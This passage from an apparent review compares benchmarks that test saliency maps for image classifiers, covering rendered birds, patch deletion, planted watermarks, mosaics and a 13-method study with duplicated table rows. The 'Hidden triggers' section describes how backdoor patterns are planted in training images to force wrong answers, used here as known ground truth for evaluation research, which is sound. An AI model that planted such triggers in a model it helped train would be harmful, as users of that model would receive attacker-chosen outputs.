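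Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks were still 93% to 99% accurate, but in each method's worst case, far less than half of the relevance fell on the right objects, even for the simple rules. They therefore regard the scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit for realistic images.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses the other advantage of rendering, the ability to change one thing at a time. Its dataset contains 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. It has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied lighting and viewpoints and random objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

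The researchers removed parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak would not be new to the networks. This avoids the main objection to perturbation scores. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, and the training labels treated them all as equally correct.

They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The test for correctness removes one part at a time and records how far the score for the bird's species falls. It then adds up the map's relevance within each part and compares the two rankings:

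correctness = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation between relevance and drop).

Suppose removing the tail lowers the model's score by 6, the beak by 4, the wings by 1, the feet by 0.2 and the eyes by 0.1. A map that ranks all five parts in this order scores 1. Swapping the feet and the eyes gives a rank correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.95. Swapping the tail and the beak gives the same score, even though those two parts matter most. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

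Completeness measures whether the map marks everything the network needs. A part counts as marked if it receives more than a set share of the relevance. Three tests then check that

- the marked parts include a set of parts that is enough to identify the species,
- the network gives the same answer when only the marked parts remain,
- the network gives a different answer when the marked parts are gone.

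A map could pass all three by marking the whole bird. To prevent this, a fourth measure gives the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the map leaves unmarked. A part or object is unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%. The completeness score is the average of this measure and the mean of the other three.

The contrast test uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture. For example, one may share its beak and feet, and the other its wings and tail. The method makes a map for each species. The beak and feet should receive more relevance in the map for the species that shares them than in the other map, and likewise for the wings and tail. Chance level is again 0.5.

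These are some of the scores in the *FunnyBirds* supplement:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
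| Vision transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BagNet | Built-in map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Every method was weak on correctness. The 0.59 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of just 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the maps find the important areas fairly well but don't reliably rank them by importance. They add that a single number per part may be too simple to describe what a network does. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. If two parts are enough to identify a species, removing any of the others may hardly change the output, so the order of those other parts means little.

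The ranking of methods depends on the network and on the score. Grad-CAM did well on VGG16, but its contrast on the vision transformer was no better than chance. Integrated gradients had the best overall average of the methods that work on any network, but RISE beat it on correctness for two of the three networks. Ignoring the signs of integrated gradients reduced its contrast on all three networks (from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50, for example), which makes sense because negative values help to show which parts don't belong to a species.

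The overall average, which gives equal weight to the three scores, is misleading for LIME. Its average was only about 0.30, although its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's maps as marking each pixel as either important or not. Such maps can't rank parts, so LIME got zero for both correctness and contrast. But LIME calculates a coefficient for every superpixel, and they could have used those coefficients to rank the parts.

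The 24 combinations don't include a trivial control, which makes the correctness scores harder to interpret. For example, a map that spread relevance evenly over the image would rank the parts by area. If larger parts tend to matter more to the networks, this map would score above 0.5 without using a network.

Hesse and colleagues also tried textured body parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but their scores hardly changed. The stadium backgrounds in SMERF had a much larger effect. One likely reason is that the correctness score used by Hesse and colleagues counts only relevance inside the bird's parts, so relevance spread over the background doesn't reduce it, whereas it does reduce the scores in SMERF.

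Exact outlines of the parts are rare outside rendered images. *Tell me why* (2025) notes that other tests of part-based explanations often draw a fixed-size box around a single point. It also notes that FunnyBirds tested only one network that explains its answers through prototypes, which are patches of training images that resemble patches of the new image. That network, ProtoPNet, had a correctness of 0.24, well below chance, and 26.3% of the patches it picked out in test images didn't touch any of the five parts. Researchers still use FunnyBirds to test new saliency methods, as in *ConEx* (October 2026).

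### Whose ground truth it is

The species in FunnyBirds differ in five parts, but a network doesn't have to use all five. If it identifies one species by its tail alone, a mask based on the design would still cover all five parts and penalise a map that marked only the tail. Removing parts would show that the eyes don't matter to this network, so the map would get full credit for leaving them unmarked. Removal provides a ground truth even when a network has learned a shortcut or gives the wrong answer, because the measurements come from the network's own output. In CLEVR-XAI, by contrast, researchers have to exclude wrong answers because the mask shows only what the network should have used.

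FunnyBirds relies on removing parts for some of its ground truth, but the sets of parts that are enough to identify a species come from the dataset's design. For the test that uses these sets, Hesse and colleagues exclude birds that the network misclassified. The ground truth applies to a network trained on birds with missing parts, and the same type of network trained only on complete birds might use the parts differently.

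Removing one part at a time works best when each part makes a separate contribution. If either of two parts is enough, both appear unimportant, as occlusion showed for the beak and the wing. If both are needed, so that the output is 1 with both parts and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and the two drops add up to twice the output. Shapley values would give each part one half in both cases, so they would not show whether the parts are substitutes or depend on each other.

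Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness score assumes a simplified network that processes each part on its own. They defend this by arguing that a saliency map involves the same simplification, since it gives each feature one value. The tests that keep or remove all the marked parts together capture some of what removing single parts misses.

The assumption also helps explain why BagNet had the highest overall average, 0.90. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, each 33 pixels wide, without relating distant patches to each other. It is therefore much closer to the simplified model behind the score than most networks are.

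### Removing patches from photographs

Nobody can render a photograph again without the dog's left ear. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted the idea by dividing ImageNet photographs into a grid of 16 patches. They blank out one patch at a time, record how far the score for the correct class falls, and add up the map's relevance in each patch. The result is the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS:

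IDSDS = average rank correlation between relevance and drop over the 16 patches.

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a random ranking.

Networks are not normally trained on images with blank patches, so Hesse and colleagues first trained each network further on photographs, half of which had one random patch missing. Earlier researchers had also retrained networks on damaged images, but they removed the pixels that a saliency method had marked. That requires a different network for every method, and the shape of the hole can itself reveal the class, for example if it has the outline of a dog. Because Hesse and colleagues choose patches at random, the position of the hole contains no information about the class, and they can test every method on the same network.

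The extra training changed the networks only slightly, though they are no longer identical to the ones people would otherwise use. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9% on complete photographs, and from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch was missing from each photograph. The probability ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average after the extra training, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

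On ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a baseline of random noise scored 0.255, the highest of any method for standard networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, integrated gradients with the same blank baseline as the test scored 0.196, RISE scored 0.131, and gradient times input scored 0.070. Adding SmoothGrad made every method worse. Without the extra training, Grad-CAM had the highest score, 0.342, compared with 0.261 for integrated gradients with random noise. BagNet's built-in maps reached 0.797, but this test also suits networks whose patches contribute separately.

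These scores measure agreement with one particular method. Occlusion with the same 16 patches would score a perfect 1, because it calculates exactly the drops that serve as ground truth. The methods tested also didn't include a central blob, which might well score above zero, so 0.255 may be less impressive than it looks.

The score is a rank correlation, so it doesn't depend on how large a network's outputs are. This let Hesse and colleagues compare networks as well as methods. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most methods also scored lower on a wider ResNet-50. Scores rose when the researchers removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers, and usually rose further without bias terms, the constants that a network adds in each layer. Maps of the raw class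 score did better than maps of the final probability. Overall, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

The lower scores for larger networks may reflect a worse ground truth rather than less truthful saliency maps. If larger networks combine information from different patches in more complicated ways, single deletions describe them less well. The deeper ResNets also lost less accuracy. Deleting the patch that mattered most lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 27 percentage points but ResNet-152's by only 21, so there may be less difference between patches to rank. This can't fully explain the lower scores, since BagNet lost only 13 points and had by far the highest score.

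Using real photographs makes the test less precise. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch is 56 by 56 pixels, so a map that highlights a dog's eye gets the same score as one that highlights the wall beside it if both are in the same patch. With 64 patches instead of 16, the overall ranking was similar, but most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to separate well. The patches also don't follow the outlines of objects, so a dog that spans four patches may look unimportant if the network can recognise it from any three.

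## Tests with real images edited to fix the deciding region

Blanking patches of a photograph shows only roughly which parts a network uses. Researchers can get a more precise answer by editing photographs so that they know the deciding region beforehand. They can add a mark that reveals the label, add a pattern that forces a wrong answer, or combine several pictures into one. The edited images keep the textures and clutter of real photographs, but researchers still need an argument that the network relies on the region they edited.

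### Planted features

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, and some of the images come from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp on them. The network could reach high accuracy by looking for the timestamp, but it could also use medical signs, so nobody knows what a correct saliency map should highlight. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label.

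They downloaded 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species. The species form four pairs that networks easily confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. For each test they took one pair and reassigned the labels: a photograph kept its label with probability r and otherwise got the label of the other species. They then edited every photograph that now had the positive label. The edit is a planted feature, a mark or change that researchers add to images so that it predicts the label. There were five kinds:

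- a blur everywhere outside a central circle
- a gradual darkening of the centre
- a shift in hue along a vertical stripe
- randomly coloured pixels in a vertical stripe
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a fixed rectangle

With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin tosses, so nothing about the bird or its surroundings predicts them. A network that ignores the edit will be right about half the time. It could do better by luck, but the probability of getting at least k of N test photographs right is only

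P = Σₙ C(N, n) / 2ᴺ, with n running from k to N,

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n photographs from N. Each pair has 200 test photographs. The probability is about 0.003 for 120 correct answers (60%) and less than 10⁻⁴³ for 190 (95%). A network with 95% accuracy must therefore use the planted feature.

Without the reassignment, high accuracy would be much weaker evidence of which region the network used. Zhou and colleagues checked a dataset from 2020 in which the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A network trained on those images could reach high accuracy using the background alone, the animal alone, or both, though the dataset's creators had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

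The accuracy argument doesn't show that the network uses every pixel of the planted feature, since one letter is enough to reveal a watermark. The score, mass accuracy on absolute values, therefore doesn't require a saliency map to highlight the whole feature. The mask covers the whole rectangle where a watermark could appear, even in photographs without one, because an empty rectangle is evidence that the label is negative.

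The argument also does not completely rule out that pixels outside the mask matter. Comparing the centre of a photograph with its surroundings helps to judge whether somebody has darkened the centre. The surroundings carry no information about the label on their own, so they are suppressors, and a faithful map might mark them. Zhou and colleagues expect nearly all the relevance to fall inside the mask, which is fair for the watermark but questionable for the changes in brightness and hue.

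They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random edit, and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) consistently put nearly all its relevance inside the mask. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside, but the masks covered an average of 40% of the image, so its score corrected for chance is only 0.48. Its success also depended strongly on the type of edit.

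The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's influence when the watermark was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. A method such as LIME can hide a watermark and measure how the output changes, but it can't easily add a watermark to an image without one.

Three further experiments varied one condition at a time. SHAP on the watermark stood out in all of them:

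| What changes | SHAP on the watermark | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The network becomes more accurate during training | Relevance in the mask rises steadily | Slight or erratic trends |
| The edit becomes more visible | Relevance in the mask rises | No consistent trend |
| The bird becomes a better clue (r rises from 0.5 to 1) | Relevance in the mask falls clearly | Mostly no trend |

The first result is what a good method should produce, because a network can only become more accurate on this task by relying more on the edit. The second is a weakness, because each network used its edit whether it was faint or obvious, so the maps should have looked much the same. The appendix to the 2021 version of *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* measures the watermark's visibility by its font size, which ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP was worse at finding the less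 visible marks, which are the ones people most need help finding.

For the third experiment, Zhou and colleagues calculated how credit for the network's accuracy should divide between the edit and the rest of the photograph. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the edit gives 1 with or without the rest, and the rest alone gives at most r. The Shapley values are therefore

edit: at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

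rest: at most ½[(r − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = ½(r − 0.5).

These limits add up to ½, so the edit's share of the credit is at least 1.5 − r. Plain gradients roughly followed this rule on photographs with a watermark, but for the other edits even SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, did not. The rule is doubtful when r is high. At r = 1, a network could ignore the watermark and recognise the bird, and a faithful map would then leave the watermark blank. The rule would still assign the watermark at least half the relevance, because it depends on the information in each part of the image, not on how the network uses it.

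Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before using it. The user trains a network that must rely on a known feature of the kind they are worried about, then checks that the method highlights that feature. The test takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a shortcut, but it uses a different network from the one people want to explain.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a pattern that makes a network give a particular wrong answer. To create one, a researcher or an attacker adds the pattern to some of the training images and labels them as a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary photographs normally but assigns the target class to almost any photograph that contains the pattern. Adding the trigger to a photograph changes the network's answer, which is direct evidence that the network relies on the trigger.

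Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, describe a network that classifies any photograph with a yellow square in the corner as a tench, a kind of fish. When they stamped the square on a picture of a harvester, a saliency map highlighted the hay.

Lin and colleagues tested seven methods on 36 networks, 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half the networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight small triggers with different textures, colours or shapes, each with its own target class. For each saliency map, they drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the highlighted edges and calculated its IoU with the trigger's rectangle. They then filled the rectangle they had drawn with pixels from the original photograph. The recovery rate is the share of photographs for which the network then returned to the right answer. Using the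 original pixels avoids the unnatural grey patch that many deletion tests leave in the image.

Averaged over the 18 networks of each kind, the scores that they published for each network come to:

| Method | IoU, one trigger | Recovery, one trigger | IoU, eight triggers | Recovery, eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
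| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

Feature ablation is a relative of occlusion that removes fixed groups of pixels. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME has the best recovery rates, but its IoU is mediocre with one trigger and second worst with eight, which suggests that its rectangles were often much too large. A rectangle around the whole photograph would restore every pixel without any saliency method. It would therefore undo every trigger and get a perfect result on their third score, which counts the pixels that still differ from the original after the filling. IoU is the only one of the three scores that penalises an oversized rectangle, and no method had the best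 IoU for every network.

One stray edge far from the trigger can lower IoU by enlarging the rectangle. On VGG-16 with a 60-pixel square, occlusion's IoU also fell from 0.54 when the square was always in the corner to 0.10 when its position was random. Occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, which may not line up with a randomly placed trigger.

The triggers were also larger than the networks needed. In some photographs, Lin and colleagues replaced most of a trigger and the network still gave the wrong answer, because the remaining strip was enough. A faithful map might therefore mark only part of a trigger, and a low IoU would not prove it wrong.

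*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) added an edge detector as a control, which Lin and colleagues had left out. The triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face that made a ResNet-50 output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Each picture was 64 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its borders were blurred so that the network would not just learn to associate sharp edges with the target class. Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods from the Captum package on 100 photographs and calculated the correlation between each map and the mask of the trigger.

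Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, on both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Plain gradients, LIME, sampled Shapley values, feature ablation and a similar method that shuffles features beat it modestly on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation, did not. The ground truth itself may have lowered some of these scores, since a map that marked exactly half of the trigger and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.69. DeepLIFT may also have been affected by a fault that Lee and colleagues later found in Captum's version.

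Occlusion came out ahead in this test but ranked near the bottom for single triggers in Lin and colleagues' test. The scoring could explain part of the disagreement, because a correlation uses the whole map, whereas a rectangle depends on its outermost edges. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on features that are very small, very large or spread over several places, so its success with compact pictures may not carry over to other triggers.

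They also question the whole approach, because a saliency map can expose a trigger only if somebody already has an image that contains it. An attacker would not supply one, and a user who did have such images might notice the wrong answers without a map.

### Shortcuts that the user does not expect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether saliency maps help people who don't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer has to check a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, but doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

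The researchers used hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they made one class predictable from a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class the shortcut predicted. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% moved, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut and class. This check is stronger than measuring overall accuracy because it changes only the shortcut and observes the effect on the network's answer.

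Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. For images with a tag, the table shows how closely the maps matched a mask of the tag. In each pair, the first number is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for a clean network:

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
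| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag better for the network that ignored it than for the one that used it. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag when the network used it, but it was also the most likely to highlight the tag when the network ignored it.

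The absolute values mean little, however, because SSIM compares two pictures in small windows and counts two black windows as a perfect match. A completely blank map would therefore score high against the mask of a small tag. The differences within each pair are more informative, and most of them are small. For the blurred background, similarity to the mask was only 0.13 to 0.35 even when the network relied on the blur.

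Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without a tag and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. Their scores are less clear-cut, because the similarity for all methods except guided backpropagation was 0.32 to 0.42. That is around the range they call weak, so the maps did differ. But two clean networks might differ as much, and an engineer with only one network would have nothing to compare it with.

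The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. People who saw only predictions gave the shortcut networks a median rating of 4 with or without a warning. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3 in both groups, so people doubted the networks but did not reject them. The only group to reject the shortcut networks, with a median of 2, had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user chooses in advance.

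These results are less encouraging than the wolf experiment, in which nearly all the students named snow after seeing the maps. Snow fills much of a photograph, and people can easily recognise it and see why it might matter. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a map can confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut, provided that the user examines images containing the shortcut and asks for the map of the class the shortcut predicts. This is a much more limited use than finding a shortcut nobody suspected.

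*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure this for every type of explanation. Even if this measure detects a difference between the explanations of clean and compromised networks, a person looking at a single map still has to notice that something is wrong.

More recent work has left much of this untested. The February 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues includes the bird photographs with reassigned labels, but none of the trigger or shortcut tests. Kuturin and colleagues' 2026 test with AI-edited photographs supported the warning about simple controls. All the trigger and shortcut networks described here were convolutional, so the results may not apply to vision transformers.

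### Objects pasted into scenes

With composite images, researchers can keep the image the same and change what the model has to classify. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 of these images, and every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

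Because objects and scenes are mixed equally, the scene does not help predict which object is present. The object network was 91.1% accurate, whereas a network that used only the scenes would get about 10%, so it must have used the objects. Its accuracy was 93.1% when Yang and Kim replaced the scenes with plain grey. The scene network was 94.0% accurate on the composites and 95.5% on the same scenes without the objects.

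Zhou and colleagues question the scene network's drop to 9.8% accuracy when only the objects remained on a grey background, because such pictures are unlike its training images. Their criticism doesn't affect the test with the objects removed, which shows ordinary scenes. It is therefore safe to say that the objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network. The main BAM score requires only this, because it measures the difference between the two networks' average saliency for the object.

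Grad-CAM had the highest score of the saliency methods. SmoothGrad came next, ahead of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful an object was. They trained ten scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in one scene class, in two, and so on up to all ten. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests, they are an excellent clue. If they appear everywhere, they are useless. To check that the networks behaved accordingly, Yang and Kim removed the dogs from bamboo forests and measured the accuracy on those images:

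| Scene classes with a dog | With the dog | Without the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 4 | 95% | 75% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% |

The dog's importance fell suddenly between six and seven classes. Grad-CAM's maps closely followed the drop in accuracy. The other saliency methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation outlined the dog in every case.

Two additional scores measure false alarms in the map of a single network. For the first, the pasted object should get less relevance than the patch of scene it covers, because the network became more confident in most of its correct answers when Yang and Kim removed the object. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best. For the second, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the network's output, then checked whether the saliency of that area changed by more than 10%.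 With most methods, it did for over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were again the exceptions.

The last score is less convincing than the others. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog, since the dog could add evidence in one place and cancel it in another. A map of random noise would also score very well, because the average of thousands of random values hardly changes from one map to the next. This may have helped plain gradients, which produce noisy maps and scored low on the comparison between networks.

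### Mosaics

BAM requires special training, but a mosaic can test an existing network. In the grid pointing game, researchers arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and request a map for one of the classes. The score is mass accuracy on the positive relevance, with the cell of that class as the mask. If a two-by-two mosaic has relevance of 5 in the correct cell and 1 in each of the others, the score is 5/8, or 0.63, against a chance level of 0.25. Because the mask is the whole cell, nobody needs to outline the objects, and a faithful map isn't penalised if the network recognises a boat by the water around it.

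Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace this version to work by Böhle and colleagues and describe a similar score, Focus, from Arias-Duart and colleagues. Focus measures the share of relevance that falls on the photographs of the requested class. Fresz and colleagues extend it to count negative relevance as an error on photographs of the requested class and as correct on the others. This gives a method credit for identifying evidence against a class, which Focus ignores.

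A network's score for a class may not depend only on the cell that shows that class. The network processes the whole mosaic and then averages the evidence from every position, so any cell can influence any score. Researchers usually choose photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, assuming that a picture so clearly of one class contains little evidence for another. However, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a mosaic with two kinds of dog in opposite corners, where the features of one dog also affect the score for the other, even though the network recognises each correctly on its own. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful, but the grid pointing game would penalise it.

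Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network so that each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classification step. In this version, called DiFull, the score for the top left photograph depends on that photograph alone, so any relevance assigned to the other three is an error, however similar their contents. There are also no unnatural borders between photographs, since the layers never process two of them together.

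They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that highlights anything resembling the class will highlight both, though only one can affect the score. In an example with butterflies, Grad-CAM highlighted the butterfly that could not affect the score. Brandt and colleagues found the same failure with unused copies of a pattern.

DiFull is easy for some methods by design. A disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, and covering it has no effect, so plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion should all pass when they work on the pixels themselves. RISE should have trouble because it still gives a pixel with no influence about the average weight of the random masks. DiFull doesn't test where the relevance falls within the correct cell, so a map that highlights the leaf behind the butterfly scores as well as one that highlights its wings.

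The modified network is also artificial, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a compromise called DiPart, which keeps the separate classification steps but lets the convolutional layers process the whole mosaic, so cells can influence each other near their borders. For networks whose units each respond to a small area, DiPart's results were very similar to DiFull's.

Their other objection concerns how people compare methods. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final classification step. Gradient methods usually go all the way back to the pixels and have to explain the entire network, which is much harder. Rao and colleagues divided each network into two parts,

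f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)),

and treated the output of f_pre as if it were the image. This let them apply every method at the same layer, whether at the pixels, in the middle or at the end. Some of the apparent differences between methods then practically disappeared. A good score for Grad-CAM on a mosaic may therefore owe more to the layer than to the method. Maps from the last layer locate objects well because that layer already responds to whole objects, but they leave out how the network got from the pixels to that point.

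Smoothing the finished integrated gradients maps also improved their scores considerably, although the gain varied between network designs. In a longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same trends in deeper convolutional networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They also tested LRP, which could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules and settings that depended on the network. Anyone using LRP to explain a new network would first need a test with a known answer to find suitable settings.

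## Thirteen methods compared on planted marks, drawings and photographs

A method's score may depend on how simple the test images are, but this is hard to check by comparing benchmarks that also differ in their methods, settings and scoring rules. In 2023, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues ran the same 13 methods on four sets of images, from a planted rectangle to ordinary photographs, and scored every map the same way. Some of the best methods on the simpler images were among the worst on the photographs.

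The score is rank accuracy, the share of a saliency map's p brightest pixels that fall inside a mask of p pixels. Four of the methods give fine-grained maps: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The other nine build their maps from a network's feature maps, which are usually much coarser than the image. These nine are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Smooth Grad-CAM++ (which averages over noisy copies of the image), Eigen-CAM, Eigen Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, two versions of Fast-CAM, and Poly-CAM, which merges coarse maps from late layers with finer ones from early layers.

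### Four datasets with less and less control

| Images | What should decide the class | Mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | A green rectangle in the bottom right corner of half the images | Exact | Over 99% |
| 481 cartoon characters | Yellow eyes for villains, white eyes for heroes | Eyes outlined by hand | 92.7% to 98.95% |
| Real traffic lights, cropped | A red or a green light | One to four per image, from segmentation software | 99.96% to 99.98% |
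| 752 photographs of 50 classes | Unknown | Objects outlined by hand | 71.6% to 77.6% |

The networks for the first three sets were ResNet-50, VGG16 and a small convolutional network called SCNN. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, replaced SCNN for the photographs.

The rectangle always had the same size and position during training, and the researchers did not rotate or flip the images, because they wanted the networks to learn that exact mark in that exact place. If the signs with a rectangle were otherwise like those without one, a network could hardly reach 99% accuracy without using the rectangle.

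The cartoons come from a series of children's toys. According to Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, eye colour is the only feature that distinguishes heroes from villains. They did not test this, and villains might also have angrier mouths or darker colours. They could easily have checked by recolouring the eyes in the test drawings and seeing whether the networks changed their answers. The test set was 20% of the drawings, so the accuracies correspond to 90 correct answers out of 96 for ResNet-50, 95 for VGG16 and 89 for SCNN.

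The traffic lights have an almost uniformly black background, which can contain few hidden clues. But in an ordinary vertical traffic light, red is at the top and green at the bottom, so a network could get the answer from the bright spot's position without using its colour. It could also use the unlit lamp, which the masks leave out.

The glow of a lamp has no sharp border, so the researchers ran several segmentation methods, such as clustering and colour thresholds, and a person discarded the obvious failures. They then scored each saliency map against every remaining mask and kept the best score. Keeping the best score is reasonable when several outlines are equally acceptable, but it raises the scores, most of all for images with several different masks.

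The photographs come from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlined objects. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection to test software that finds and labels objects. Fifteen annotators drew each outline with about 400 to 500 points, and group leaders and inspectors checked the results. When four people outlined the same 100 photographs, their masks had an average IoU of 98.7%. In the 50-class version, 745 of the 752 photographs contain only one of the labelled categories. The masks therefore mark objects very accurately, but they come from human judgement and contain no information about what a network uses.

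### Repeated rows in the traffic sign results

The published scores for the traffic signs contain what looks like a copying error. Four pairs of methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, on all three networks:

| Pair | SCNN | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and Eigen-CAM | 0.5760 | 0.8657 | 0.8576 |
| Guided Grad-CAM and Eigen Grad-CAM | 0.7879 | 0.8695 | 0.8663 |
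| Guided backpropagation and LayerCAM | 0.6444 | 0.8693 | 0.8659 |
| Grad-CAM and Poly-CAM | 0.6550 | 0.8519 | 0.8367 |

The last four rows of the published table repeat its second to fifth rows in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Eigen Grad-CAM's score is also doubtful. The paper's text names it as one of the two winners but describes its maps as reversed for images with a rectangle, and a reversed map should score close to zero. The scores of Eigen-CAM, Eigen Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Poly-CAM are probably the wrong ones, but the table alone isn't enough to prove it. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. Neither the copy of the article in the US National Library of Medicine's archive nor a co-author's web page about it mentions one.

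That leaves five methods with scores of their own. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on the two large networks. The two versions of Fast-CAM scored only 0.49 on VGG16 and 0.65 on ResNet-50, because their maps highlighted a blurry area around the rectangle. All five scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on SCNN, although it was as accurate as the two larger networks. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had more capacity to overfit and so concentrated more on the exact area of the rectangle.

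### Moving and enlarging the rectangle

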